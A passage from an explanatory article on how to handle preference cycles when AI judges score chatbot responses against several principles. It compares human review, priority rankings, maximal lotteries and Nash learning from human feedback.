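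Gupta and Kumar recommend sending cases with cycles to people, who can consider what the user needs or notice that a principle doesn't fit the case. But with some judges and criteria, more than half of their articles had a cycle, so this could mean reviewing most of the material. Gupta and Kumar also calculated, for each of the judge's scores, a range meant to contain the human score at least 90% of the time. They suggest considering human review when that range covers the whole scale from 1 to 5. For fluency, the ranges included an average of 4.8 to 5 of the five possible scores, so nearly every summary would qualify. People may also disagree about the case or produce cycles themselves.

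Stating which principle takes priority makes explicit a choice that a repair leaves hidden. If honesty comes first, the ranking is B, C, A, and anyone can see why. The developer can also write the priority into the principles as exceptions, as in Clifford and colleagues' rewritten lists. A strict priority is crude because even a trivial difference in honesty outweighs a large one in harmlessness. Letting the judge ignore small differences reduces this problem but can bring cycles back.

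Some methods allow cycles and don't produce a ranking. A maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory, picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other response would beat the pick by majority on average. If the three principles count equally, each back-pain answer gets a probability of one-third. With weights of 45%, 30% and 25%, the probabilities are 50% for A, 10% for B and 40% for C. Against this mixture, A wins by 40 points when the pick is B, one time in ten, and loses by 10 points when it is C, four times in ten. These gains and losses cancel out, as they do for B and C. The lottery would never pick the slightly worse copy of A.

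A lottery may give two users with the same question different advice purely by chance. Whichever answer it selects, a majority of the principles prefers another one. Randomness may be acceptable when the answers differ in style, but it is harder to defend when one of them exaggerates or carries a risk. A lottery also produces probabilities for choosing responses, which a developer can't simply use as reward scores.

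Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to training. It uses a model that predicts which of two responses a judge or person would prefer, and trains the chatbot so that no rival chatbot would win more than half of the comparisons against it. In practice, it also keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The method doesn't need a single score for each response, so its goal is still achievable when preferences form a cycle. But training against changing opponents can loop without settling, and is more complicated than maximizing a fixed reward. The method also doesn't distinguish a real conflict from a judge's mistake, so if position bias or a misreading of "honest" caused the cycle, the chatbot learns to satisfy those mistaken preferences too.
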